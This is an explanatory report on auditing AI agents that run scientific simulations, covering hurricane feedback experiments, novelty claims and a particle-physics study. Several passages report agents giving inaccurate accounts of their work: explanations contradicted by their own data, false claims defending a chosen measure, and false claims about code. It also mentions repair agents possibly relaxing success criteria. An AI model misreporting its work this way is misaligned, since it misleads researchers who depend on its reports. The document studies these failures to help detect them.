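| Cut the run short before the flow had settled | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 |

The check found 14 of the 16 faults, but it also flagged every clean copy, so this experiment does not show that it can tell good runs from bad ones. Somasekharan and colleagues explain that the instructions for the clean copies mentioned pictures the test did not draw, so they expect fewer false alarms in normal use. That is plausible, but the missing pictures may also have triggered some of the 14 detections. They report that in the system's ordinary work the check caught 7 of 21 silent failures, a much lower rate.

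In the two shortened runs it missed, the stated end time matched when the run stopped, so the pictures looked complete. Somasekharan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary program should first test whether the main quantities are still drifting. A weather experiment could use the same kind of program to confirm that the soil was wet when the storm formed.

Another task includes a control that any tester could copy. The system added a new term to a turbulence formula and first ran it with the term's strength set to zero. The flow matched that of the original formula to four decimal places, which shows that the new code did not change the flow by itself. As the strength rose from 0 to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, the point where the flow reattached to the surface moved from 7.73 to 7.70, 7.68 and 7.66 times the height of the hill. This is good evidence that the term has an effect in the simulator.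 The effect is tiny compared with the gap between these results and a far more detailed simulation, which put the point at 4.51. The system also tried only one grid.

An agent that repairs failed runs may also change the experiment. Somasekharan and colleagues forbid their agents to switch to a different factor or relax the success criteria to get a difficult case to run, but a person still judges whether a repair has changed the experiment.

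Inspecting images of the simulated storms would not reveal the errors that Ancell describes. The storms in the control and perturbed runs could both look realistic even if the distance between them had nothing to do with the soil.

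## How is a feedback tested, and how can one tell whether it is new?

In a feedback, an effect acts back on its cause, as when wet soil moves a storm and the storm then changes the soil. Wet soil can also move a storm without this loop. When the loop exists, the difference between a control run and a perturbed run combines the direct effect with the loop's contribution. To claim a feedback, as TianJi's developers do, researchers have to separate the two.

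### How much a loop adds

Take the loop between wind, evaporation and sea temperature that He and colleagues studied, with invented numbers. Suppose that a drop in the wind warms a patch of sea, and that the warmer water weakens the wind further. Let D be the direct response, meaning the warming that would occur if the wind did not react to the sea. Let T be the total response, and let f be the fraction of that total which the loop supplies. Then T = D + fT, which rearranges to

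total response = direct response / (1 − f).

If the direct warming is 1 °C, a loop with f = 0.5 doubles it to 2 °C, and one with f = 0.6 raises it to 2.5 °C. A negative f means the loop opposes the change, so with f = −1 the sea warms by only 0.5 °C.

The formula assumes that f stays the same as the response grows, which is rarely true for large changes. If f reaches 1, the response has no settled value, and the disturbance grows until something outside the formula stops it. Small errors in f also matter more as f approaches 1. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total response by a quarter, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

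A simulator gives both quantities if the researcher can break the loop. In the example, one run lets the wind respond to the warmer sea and another holds the wind at its reduced speed. If the sea warms by 2.5 °C in the first run and 1 °C in the second, then f = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6.

With two loops the fractions add, so that T = D / (1 − f₁ − f₂). If each is 0.3, the total is again 2.5 times the direct response. Cutting either loop reduces this to 1.43 times, a loss of 1.07, and then cutting the other reduces it to 1, a loss of only 0.43. The two loops are equally strong, but the second one cut seems less than half as important. The share of an effect that a feedback "accounts for" therefore means little unless one also knows which other feedbacks were operating.

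### Why rising together is not enough

Meteorologists have argued for decades about a feedback loop in hurricanes called wind-induced surface heat exchange, or WISHE. A hurricane takes heat from the sea, mostly through evaporation, and stronger wind increases the evaporation. If the extra heat strengthens the storm, the wind rises again. Kerry Emanuel argued in 1986 that hurricanes intensify and persist only because of heat transfer they themselves cause.

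In 2013 Miyamoto and Takemi simulated a hurricane whose wind and heat supply rose together during its fastest growth, and they took this as a sign that the loop was at work. Montgomery, Persing and Smith (2015), in *Putting to rest WISHE-ful misconceptions for tropical cyclone intensification*, object that the association does not show a causal link. Their objection is especially strong for a simulation, because weather models usually compute the heat flow from the sea with a formula of the form

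heat flow = C × wind speed × (difference between sea and air),

where C is a coefficient for how readily heat passes into the air. Unless the difference shrinks, the program has to give more heat when the wind rises. Heat and wind would rise together even if some other process were strengthening the wind and the extra heat did nothing.

A tester can examine each link separately. The tester first changes the wind speed in the heat formula and checks how much more heat leaves the sea, then adds heat by some other means, such as raising C, and checks whether the storm strengthens. Suppose that 10 per cent more wind brings 8 per cent more heat, and that 10 per cent more heat brings 5 per cent more wind. For small changes, the strength of the loop is then about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and if either factor were zero there would be no loop.

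Even if both links hold, the feedback may not work, because the extra heat may arrive too late or in the wrong part of the storm to strengthen the wind that produced it. The remaining step is a mechanism-denial experiment. Researchers run a simulation in which they switch off or cap one link of the proposed mechanism, let the rest of the storm run as before, and see whether the phenomenon still occurs.

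### Hurricanes with the loop cut

Cutting the feedback in a simulated hurricane requires a small change to the heat formula. The program uses the actual wind speed up to a set limit, and the limit itself when the wind is faster. With a limit of 10 metres per second, the simulated wind can still rise to 60 metres per second, but the sea gives up heat as if the wind were blowing at 10.

Montgomery and three co-authors tried this in 2009 in two simulators, with caps of about 5 to 10 m/s, close to the speed of the ordinary trade winds. The storms still intensified. In the main simulator, the capped storm started to develop about an hour later than the control and was never more than 15 m/s weaker. When the researchers repeated the comparison without the cooling effect of evaporating rain, the storms again grew without the loop.

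The 2015 experiments used a more advanced cloud model. Each simulation began with the same weak vortex, which had winds of 13 m/s, in still air over a sea at about 26 °C.

| | No cap | Cap at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest growth over 20 hours | 16 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Heat from the sea near the centre during growth | at least 300 W/m² | about 150 W/m² |
| Highest wind | 60 m/s | 48 m/s |

A storm with a cap of 5 m/s developed later still, but it also intensified. When the researchers removed the heat flow from the sea, the vortex did not intensify. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that a hurricane needs some heat from the sea but does not need the supply to increase with the wind. On their account, rotating thunderstorms intensify the hurricane. Each one concentrates the spin of the air around it, air flowing towards the hurricane's centre gathers these patches of spin, and a modest supply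 of heat is enough to keep the thunderstorms going. They describe the loop as neither essential nor the dominant way such storms intensify.

### What a cap does to growth in general

Zhang and Emanuel (2016), in *On the Role of Surface Fluxes and WISHE in Tropical Cyclone Intensification*, accept that a hurricane can intensify without the loop. They deny that this makes the loop unimportant, and begin their argument with a simpler case, a parcel of warm air rising through an unstable atmosphere. Let w be its upward speed and B its buoyancy, in units chosen to remove the constants. For rising air,

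dw/dt = B − w²

dB/dt = w.

In the first equation, buoyancy speeds the parcel up and drag slows it down. In the second, the parcel becomes more buoyant as it rises, because the air around it gets colder relative to the parcel. Speed and buoyancy therefore increase each other, and this feedback makes both grow exponentially while the drag is small.

If we cap the buoyancy in the first equation at B_cap, further rising adds nothing to the push once B passes the cap, so the loop is cut. The parcel still accelerates until drag balances the push, at a speed of √B_cap, which is 2 for a cap of 4 and 1 for a cap of 1. Its speed grows to some extent with any cap above zero. By the standard of mechanism denial, the feedback is therefore "not necessary" for warm air to rise, yet it determines how fast the air rises and where the growth ends.

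This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a capped run that a feedback hardly matters, but it also weakens Emanuel's side. If nearly every unstable system can grow with its feedback capped, then the 1986 claim that storms depend exclusively on heat they draw themselves was too strong, at least for storms already under way.

Zhang and Emanuel then derive how a cap should affect the strongest wind a hurricane reaches. In the simple theory, the square of that wind is proportional to C. Let V_pot be the peak without a cap. When the wind V is above the cap, the sea supplies heat as though C were smaller by the factor V_cap/V, so that

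V² = V_pot² × V_cap / V,

and therefore

V = V_cap^(1/3) × V_pot^(2/3).

If V_pot is 70 m/s, the peak is about 46 m/s with a cap of 20 m/s, about 37 with a cap of 10, and about 29 with a cap of 5. Severe caps leave a substantial storm because of the cube root. Cutting the cap from 10 to 5 m/s halves the heat that the sea supplies at a given sea–air difference but lowers the peak by only about a fifth.

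The formula probably overstates how much the loop matters in a full simulation. With V_pot set to 60 m/s, the wind speed of Montgomery and colleagues' uncapped storm, the formula gives 33 m/s with a 10 m/s cap, whereas their simulated storm reached 48 m/s. Zhang and Emanuel acknowledge that even the fuller version of their theory generally gives weaker winds than their simulations. One reason is that the theory leaves out how falling pressure in the storm's centre lets the sea supply more heat.

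### Sixty-five storms and Hurricane Edouard

Zhang and Emanuel tested the theory in WRF, the weather model that TianJi also runs. They ran 13 configurations five times each, changing only the moisture near the surface by small random amounts between the five runs. The control had no cap. The other 12 configurations combined a cap of 5, 10 or 20 m/s with a value of C that was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the control's.

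With the control's value of C, the capped storms grew more slowly and ended up weaker, as the theory predicts. But storms with a 20 m/s cap and one and a half times that value of C reached 70 to 75 m/s, about the same as the control. In those runs, heat left the sea more readily than in the control when the wind was below 30 m/s, and less readily when it was above. So extra heat while a storm is weak can apparently make up for the missing feedback later. Zhang and Emanuel do not draw this conclusion, but it fits Montgomery and colleagues' view that the amount of heat matters more than whether it rises with the wind.

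The simulations described so far started with a ready-made vortex in calm surroundings. Zhang and Emanuel also simulated Hurricane Edouard, which formed in the Atlantic in September 2014. Without a cap, the model produced a category 3 hurricane, which agreed well with observations. Lower caps produced weaker storms, and with a cap of 5 m/s the storm developed little and did not become a hurricane.

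They suggest that the surroundings explain the difference. Real storms often face wind shear, a change in wind with height that tilts the storm or mixes dry air into it. A storm in calm air can grow slowly, but one that shear is weakening may have to grow quickly to survive. The loop could therefore be unnecessary in calm air but decisive under shear.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment on Edouard does not establish it. Zhang and Emanuel show only one run at each cap, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a major hurricane and none. A cap of 5 m/s also restricts more than the loop. Trade winds blow at that speed or faster without a hurricane, so if the cap applied across the whole map, the air flowing into Edouard would have been drier before the storm influenced it. The experiment would be more convincing with the shear removed, because their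 explanation implies that Edouard should then have developed even with the cap.

### "Not necessary" does not mean "unimportant"

The two groups agree on much of what happens in a capped simulation but disagree about what it means, partly because they tested different claims under the same name.

| Claim about the loop | What the capped runs show |
|---|---|
| A hurricane cannot intensify without it | False for an established vortex in calm air; Edouard hardly developed with the lowest cap |
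| It makes hurricanes intensify faster | True in Zhang and Emanuel's runs; Montgomery and colleagues found only a slight difference before hurricane strength |
| It makes mature hurricanes stronger | The evidence supports this in both groups' runs |
| It works through the particular steps in the theory | A cap cannot settle this |

Montgomery and colleagues focus on the first claim, while Zhang and Emanuel focus on the next two. Montgomery and colleagues also found that textbooks, glossaries and courses use "WISHE" inconsistently, sometimes for the loop, sometimes for any transfer of heat by wind, and sometimes for a theory of how strong a hurricane can get. A capped run could refute WISHE in one of these senses without refuting it in the others.

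Such a dispute can obscure the size of the effect. If 60 and 48 m/s were sustained surface winds, one storm would be a category 4 hurricane and the other a category 2. That difference would be important to anyone living on a coast, even though both storms intensified. An AI system that summarized the two runs as "feedback refuted" would be right about the first claim but badly misleading about the third.

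Montgomery and colleagues also argue that the greater strength of their uncapped storm does not by itself show that the feedback works through its supposed steps. The wind may have brought in more heat, which the thunderstorms used in the same way as in the capped run. The cap both removed the heat supply's dependence on wind and cut that supply by half or more, so the experiment cannot show which change weakened the storm.

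### Cutting a loop also changes the average

Mechanism-denial experiments often have side effects like the warmer ground and weaker jet in the Sahel simulations. Researchers developed a partial remedy while studying the Madden–Julian oscillation, a huge area of rain that travels slowly eastwards over the Indian and Pacific oceans and typically returns every one to two months.

Ma and Kuang (2015), in *A mechanism-denial study on the Madden-Julian Oscillation*, tested whether the oscillation depends on waves from outside the tropics. As a control, they ran a global model for 15 years with the sea surface held at February conditions. Then they suppressed the waves by pulling the weather outside the tropics back towards its average in the control. The oscillation weakened, but so did the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and the average conditions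 in the tropics changed too. This result alone therefore could not show that the oscillation needs the waves.

In a second version, Ma and Kuang kept the average state where it had been. They added a constant correction to the model's equations, which offset the steady drift that the cut would otherwise cause. They also used nudging, a gentle pull back towards the control's average. For a quantity X with average X̄, nudging adds a term of the form

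−(X − X̄) / τ

to the rate at which X changes, where τ sets how slowly the pull acts. If τ were a few days, the pull would flatten the oscillation along with the drift. Ma and Kuang chose an effective τ longer than the oscillation's own timescale, so that the pull corrected slow drift while the rain could still come and go. With the average state held in place, suppressing the waves no longer weakened the oscillation. The first result had come from the side effect.

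They used the same approach to cut two loops inside the tropics. They cut the loop between wind and evaporation by replacing the heat flow from the sea with its average from the control, so that the sea supplied its usual amount of heat but no longer responded to changes in the wind. The comparison showed that this loop slows the oscillation's eastward travel. A similar cut showed that a loop between storm clouds and radiation strengthens the oscillation.

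This method is harder to apply to a hurricane because a growing storm has no steady average to preserve. Researchers could give the capped storm the same total heat as the control each hour, in a pattern that doesn't depend on the capped storm's wind, but they would have to choose where in the storm to put it. Holding the average fixed also excludes part of the effect of waves from outside the tropics, since the real atmosphere's average state would change if those waves vanished. Letting the average drift captures the whole effect, while holding it fixed tests whether the waves drive the oscillation directly. Reporting both runs, as Ma and Kuang did, shows how much of the result is direct and how much comes through the changed average.

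A simulator's faults remain even when the average is held steady. In an earlier study of the same oscillation, *A mechanism denial study on the Madden-Julian oscillation*, Kim, Sobel and Kang (2011) cut three loops one at a time and in combination. Cutting the link between wind and heat made the oscillation stronger, so the loop was opposing it in their model. They traced this to the model's strong winds, which were in a different position relative to the rain than in observations, so the extra heat weakened the storms instead of strengthening them. Both links were present in the model, but the loop may have the opposite sign in nature. Cutting the wind loop no longer had this effect when they also cut the loop between clouds and radiation, a dependence that testing the wind loop alone would not have revealed. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments in other models.

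### New to whom?

A feedback can pass all these tests and already be well known. When developers say that an AI system found a "previously unnoticed" feedback, they may mean that it was absent from the user's prompt, absent from the published literature, or unknown to anybody. These are very different achievements, and each needs its own check.

To check whether the prompt suggested the feedback, researchers need a complete record of what the system received, including background instructions, the papers it looked up, and any remarks people made while it was working. A prompt may point to a feedback without naming it, for example by including a question about why storms near a warm patch of sea are so strong. Researchers can also ask the same language model to list the feedbacks that might operate, before giving it any simulation output. If the "discovery" is on that list, the model could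 have supplied it from its training, and the simulations at most tested it.

A search for a feedback's name can miss earlier descriptions of it. Emanuel's 1986 paper described the hurricane loop as an air–sea interaction theory, and the term WISHE came later. Other scientists had already argued in the early 1950s that heat from the ocean powers hurricanes. Zhang and Emanuel point out that a theory published in 1964 was also a feedback, in which clouds supply heat to the cyclone and the cyclone supplies moisture to the clouds. If an AI system proposed this feedback today in new words, a search for those words might find no match. A better search covers each link separately, uses several names for each quantity, and includes theses and conference abstracts. Even this search can miss things, so researchers should report what they searched and when, and claim only that they found no earlier description.

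No search can show that a feedback was unknown to everybody. Researchers can ask specialists likely to know of it, ideally before announcing anything, and they can withdraw the claim if somebody produces dated notes or drafts. Until then, they can say only that nobody they asked had seen it.

A dispute in biology shows how a finding can be new in one of the three meanings but not in another. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model had made a discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases and reported a long array of repeats beside an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known method of gene editing.

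Biologists already knew the enzyme, and the claim of novelty concerned the repeats and a partner gene. Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". His team had used Claude in its research and had shared unpublished material with it. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, which he said he could not demonstrate, but he thought more human direction and prior knowledge went into the search than the word "autonomous" implies.

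Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports these statements and quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman as saying, "Many of us know about these systems."

The system may be new to the literature even if several biologists already knew of it, so Anthropic's statement about publications does not rule out Mestre's claim about unpublished work. How new the finding was to the model depends on its training data and the full record of the search. Outsiders cannot compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's until he publishes it.

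### Patterns chosen after the run

A new pattern may also be due to chance. An agent searching a weather model's output can compare wind, heat, rain and cloud at many heights and times, and it will naturally report the most striking relation. Some of these relations will pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level by chance alone, like the points on the sea-ice maps.

Suppose that two patterns out of 100 are real and that the test detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. On average, 1.6 real patterns and 4.9 accidental ones will pass, so only about a quarter of the agent's findings are real. If the agent then tests each of these findings on fresh runs, about 1.3 real patterns and 0.2 accidental ones will pass again, raising the real share to 84 per cent. Measuring the original runs more carefully could not achieve this, because the accidental patterns would still be in them.

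Here too, the tester has to write down the prediction before the new runs start. A new ensemble for the same day can rule out chance variation, but checking whether the pattern holds on other days requires other storms. For a suspected feedback, the best second test is usually to break the feedback loop. An agent that noticed heat and wind rising together could predict that a 10 m/s cap will lower the peak wind by at least 10 m/s, then run a new ensemble with and without the cap.

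Anthropic's search also needed a second test, because the agents sorted through more than 200,000 enzymes, kept 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Human scientists then infected bacteria with a virus that carries the repeats and found that the cells copied the array into distinct short RNA molecules. According to Recul, this shows that the repeats are used for something, but not what.

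## Can an AI's stated mechanism be checked against its own results?

New runs can show that a pattern is real without showing that the agent's explanation of it is correct. Synthetic Universes and EurekaBench could judge explanations against a known law or experts' findings, but no such standard exists for a new phenomenon. Anyone can still check whether the data from an agent's simulations fit its explanation. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) did this for a problem in particle physics.

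### Telling two particles apart by their light

Muons are heavier relatives of electrons. Both give off a faint glow, called Cherenkov light, when they move through ice faster than light does. Physicists place sensors in glacial ice to detect this light and want to know which kind of particle produced it.

At the energy Eulig chose, a muon travels 100 to 200 metres through the ice and gives off light all along its track, at about 42 degrees to its direction of motion. Light that reaches a sensor directly therefore comes from only a small part of the track, and the first photons tend to arrive close together. An electron sets off a shower of other particles within a few metres. Their light goes out in many directions and reaches the sensor with a less distinct start.

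A useful measure of this difference is the share of photons that arrive almost immediately:

F = (photons within 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons detected).

If a sensor detects 14 photons from a muon and 5 of them arrive within that nanosecond, F is 5/14, or about 0.36. Muons should have a higher F than electrons.

Eulig gave a coding agent Geant4, a widely used program that simulates how particles pass through matter. The agent had to find out whether the arrival times of light at a single sensor can tell muons from electrons when the particle passes 10 to 25 metres away. It ran the simulations, 50 particles at a time, wrote its own analysis code and finished with a report. Eulig used four prompts:

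- The open prompt gave the question and the practical constraints, but no method.
- The five-step prompt made the agent plan its plots, run the simulations, look again for anything it had missed, write a section on what could be wrong, and only then draw conclusions.
- The guided prompt explained the physics and defined F.
- The misleading prompt suggested, correctly for most distances, that muon light is more spread out in time, and, wrongly, that electrons produce more early light. It asked for the single best measure and a physical explanation of why it works.

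Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each prompt five times, for 20 episodes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted every prompt once, for another 8. Eulig counted an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent had demonstrated a real difference between the particles but its own data contradicted its explanation. The contradiction could be outright, or it could appear at a distance that the agent's general claim covered.

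| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 of 5 | No | No |
| Five-step | 0 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Guided | 0 of 5 | No | No |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Claude was able to do the analysis when given the guided prompt. All five agents computed F correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where the sensor detects only about four photons per particle. With the open prompt, none of the five chose F as its main measure.

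These results are only weak evidence that the five-step prompt fixes the problem for Claude. Four of the five agents given that prompt abandoned arrival times, so they offered no explanation of the timing that could be wrong. Three of them used the number of photons instead, and one used a statistical combination of several quantities. The sample is also very small. If three failures fell at random among the ten episodes with the open and five-step prompts, all three would land in the open group one time in twelve.

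### How a moving window misled three agents

The three Claude agents that failed with the open prompt all used a reasonable-sounding measure of early light. For each event, meaning one particle's passage, they computed the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of the time between the first and last photon. At 10 metres, this share was higher for electrons. The agents concluded that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst of early light.

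| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Share within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 17 m | 0.28 | 0.14 |

With a fixed one-nanosecond window, the same events give the opposite order. Muons have the sharper start, and the agents' explanation is wrong.

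The relative window failed because its length depends on when the last photon arrives. Near the track, the sensor typically detects 114 photons from an electron and 14 from a muon. Suppose the light from both particles has identical timing, and each photon has a 1 per cent chance of arriving about 400 nanoseconds late and otherwise arrives within 40 nanoseconds. The chance of at least one late photon is then 68 per cent for an event with 114 photons and 13 per cent for one with 14. With a late photon, the first quarter of the event lasts about 100 nanoseconds and contains almost all the photons. Without one, it lasts at most 10 nanoseconds and contains far fewer. Electrons would therefore seem to have more early light even though the timing was the same.

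At 25 metres, the two particles produce similar numbers of photons, and the difference disappeared. The agents noticed this and limited their claims to where the pattern held, but their explanation for it was wrong. None of them tried a fixed window.

### Rejecting a false hint is not the same as explaining the data

All five Claude agents given the misleading prompt computed F themselves and then rejected the prompt's false suggestion. This is a strength, because an agent that deferred to its instructions would have repeated the error.

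One of the five nevertheless chose the spread in arrival times as its best measure and defended the choice with false claims. Its stated reason was that the track length and the angle of the light give muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own results at 10 metres gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed F for supposedly ranking the two particles inconsistently, but in its table muons had the higher F at all three distances: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25.

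Eulig tested the track explanation by discarding the latest 5 per cent of photons in each event and recomputing the spread. For muons at 10 metres, the spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. If the geometry of the track caused the spread, most of the photons should contribute to it, but most of it came from a few late photons, which had scattered in the ice or come from electrons that the muon knocked loose. The same trimming hardly changed F.

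The two Gemini models show how easy it is to find a physical explanation for either answer. With the five-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electron light is more spread out at every distance because of how showers develop, while Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that muon light is more spread out because of the angle at which muons emit it. In both models' data, electrons had the larger spread at 10 metres and muons at 20 and 25, so each model had generalised from part of the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed classifying particles at 10 metres as muons if their spread exceeded 3.79 nanoseconds, which would have mostly selected electrons.

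### Moving the claim to a neighbouring regime

Eulig proposes two checks. One tests the stated mechanism under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it:

1. Write down the agent's physical explanation of why its measure separates the particles.
2. Derive from it which particle should have the higher value at a neighbouring distance.
3. Look up the agent's results at that distance, or run one more simulation if there are none.
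4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the mechanism before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation implies that electrons should have the larger spread at 20 metres. In its own run, the spread was 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the explanation fails. Checking explanations against the agents' existing results in this way caught four of the seven wrong mechanisms: all three from the Gemini models and the one from Claude with the misleading prompt.

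Someone can run this check without knowing the right mechanism, but they need a simulator they trust in the new conditions and an explanation specific enough to imply a direction. The explanation "the two particles interact differently with the ice" would pass at every distance because it implies no particular result.

The check is less reliable than the four steps suggest, because one simulation of 50 particles may be too few. Muons have the larger spread at 25 metres across many runs, but 5 of the 26 single runs at that distance gave the opposite order. A claim that is true on average would therefore fail the check about one time in five. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the misleading prompt, electrons had the larger spread in its own run at 25 metres, yet it called the spread a robust measure. The agent deserved the flag because it had seen this result and explained it away as scattering,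 but a reviewer would have been wrong to conclude that electrons generally have the larger spread at that distance. The remedy is to run an ensemble of simulations, as is done for storms in weather models.

### Recomputing the quantity from the agent's own data

The three agents with the relative window had already limited their claims, so a test at a neighbouring distance would not clearly have contradicted them. For these cases, Eulig has a reviewer identify the physical quantity that the explanation is about, compute it from the agent's stored data with an established measure, and compare the result with the explanation. Here the quantity was the sharpness of the first burst of light, and the measure was F. This check exposed all three errors without any new simulation.

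The reviewer must already know a sound measure, so Eulig recommends the recomputation for repeating known results or testing agents on established physics, but not for new problems.

Even an established measure like F may depend partly on the number of photons, because the earliest of 114 photons is likely to be further ahead of the rest than the earliest of 14. One could randomly discard photons from the electron events until both particles had the same number, then compute F again. Any difference in F that remained would be due to the timing.

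For a new problem, a reviewer can still compute the quantity under several reasonable definitions, such as windows of one, five and ten nanoseconds and a fixed fraction of the event. If the order of the particles changes, the explanation depends on the choice of definition, which the agent has to justify.

Neither check can confirm a mechanism. A wrong mechanism that gives the right order at every distance tested will pass.

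### How much weight the study can bear

The two checks together caught all seven wrong mechanisms, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes. The result therefore doesn't show how many new wrong mechanisms the checks would catch or how often they would flag a correct one.

One person also did all the classification. The abstract on the conference's website reports four Gemini episodes, but the full paper reports three. The difference is probably a borderline case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, although its measure scored only 0.56 there and guessing would score 0.5. The full paper classes this as an ordinary wrong answer. Eulig also judged only the reasoning in the final reports, which may differ from how the model reached its choice.

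All 28 episodes concern one question in one simulator. The Gemini models ran in different software from Claude, which may account for some of the differences between them. The study supports Eulig's claim that the failure occurs, and Eulig makes no claim about how common it is.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the counts are a poor guide to current ones. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked two generations of Gemini to find faulty simulation programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified a program as faulty, 21 per cent of its justifications made false claims about the code, compared with 3.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

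Newer models still have trouble reaching conclusions that are both correct and well supported. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 language models explore simulated rooms, most of which had one altered physical law. Nobody told the models to look for it. They had to cite the exploration steps that supported each conclusion. A separate model judged whether the reported law was right and whether the recorded experiments justified everything in the report.

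| Model | Right law | All claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra almost always claimed only what its evidence supported, but it often didn't find the full law. In one room it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 found about as many laws, but none of its reports was adequately supported. A single unsupported claim fails the whole report, which is a strict standard. The two models with the most supported reports were OpenAI's, and the judge was an OpenAI model too, so it may have favoured them.

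One of GPT-6 Astra's successes is an example of good support for a mechanism. When a red ball hit a blue one, both changed colour. The balls might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. Repeating the collision could not distinguish these explanations, so GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

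### Making the agent commit to a causal model

Eulig's checks come after the agent has written its report. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds similar checks into the research itself. Like Murphy's system, its agent keeps several candidate causal models, usually six, and looks for experiments for which they predict different results. Each model has a diagram of causes, any hidden factors, and equations with numerical values. The agent records each model's prediction before running an experiment. If a prediction fails, the agent writes a verbal rule describing what the model missed, then revises the model. It adjusts the values and equations first and changes the causes only if it has to. It then tests the revised model against all earlier experiments and discards it if it contradicts their results.

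In one simulated world, the agent had to find a force that weakens with distance faster than 1/distance. After 9 rounds, its model made acceleration proportional to 1/distance, so the force was too strong at medium range. By round 30, it had added a factor that weakens the force at those distances. By round 59, it had also corrected the force at very short range, and the model matched the true law. Because each version was explicit, a reader could see which failure had led to which change.

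Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. With GPT-5.5, the average score for explanations rose from 51.64 to 75.09 per cent, and the prediction error fell about a hundredfold. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.09% |
| Agent may rewrite its models freely | 70.73% |
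| One causal model instead of six | 63.27% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.18% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.45% |

The agent's score fell by more than a third when it wrote its hypotheses in prose instead of as explicit models. This supports the idea that a mechanism is easier to correct when it has to produce definite predictions. But explicit models gave no advantage when the agent chose its experiments at random, so the agent also needs experiments that can distinguish between competing mechanisms.

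Such a method would probably have stopped the Claude agent from claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, because its results at 10 metres contradicted that number. It might not have helped the three agents with the relative window, because a causal model can correctly predict a badly chosen measure and still be wrong about what the measure represents.

The diagrams also cannot contain loops. To represent a feedback, the agent would have to write it as a sequence in time, in which today's wind affects tomorrow's sea temperature, which affects the wind the day after. All the tests took place in simulated environments, where experiments are easy to run and Zhao and colleagues knew the right answer.

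### A checklist for auditing a stated mechanism

A reviewer can apply these steps to any agent that keeps its simulation output, including one that runs a weather model, as TianJi does:

1. Copy the mechanism from the final report, one causal link per line, with the conditions under which the agent says it holds.
2. Recompute the main result from the stored output, not from the agent's summary.
3. For each link, write down a result that would contradict it, including its direction and, if possible, its size.
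4. Search the agent's existing results for such contradictions, especially in runs that the report mentions only briefly.
5. Test the mechanism in a neighbouring regime that the claim covers, with enough runs to rule out chance.
6. Recompute the key measure with other reasonable definitions, with equal sample sizes, and without the few most extreme values.
7. Name at least one rival mechanism and find an experiment for which the two predict different results.
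8. If the mechanism passes, record which conditions and rivals the tests covered, and call it "not contradicted" rather than "confirmed".

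## What did the TianJi weather experiments show?

Zhang and colleagues presented TianJi in March 2026 as the first AI system able to run a complex weather model by itself to test physical mechanisms. Its two main experiments tested how dry soil affects a line of thunderstorms and how a warmer sea affects a typhoon. They conclude that AI is turning from a "black-box predictor" into an "interpretable scientific collaborator". Their paper gives enough numbers for an outsider to check that conclusion. The audit below is an independent reading of those numbers, and the team may be able to answer some of the questions it raises from their stored output.

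### How the system works

One half of TianJi produces hypotheses. Language-model agents acting as host, researcher and chief scientist search the literature, debate candidate hypotheses and score one another's proposals. Zhang and colleagues say the debate suppresses invented facts and biased reasoning, but if the agents run on the same language model, they may share its mistakes.

The other half tests a hypothesis. A planning agent breaks the work into tasks and gives each to a worker agent. The workers prepare the weather data, set up and run WRF, and analyse the output. The planner checks the result of each task before moving on.

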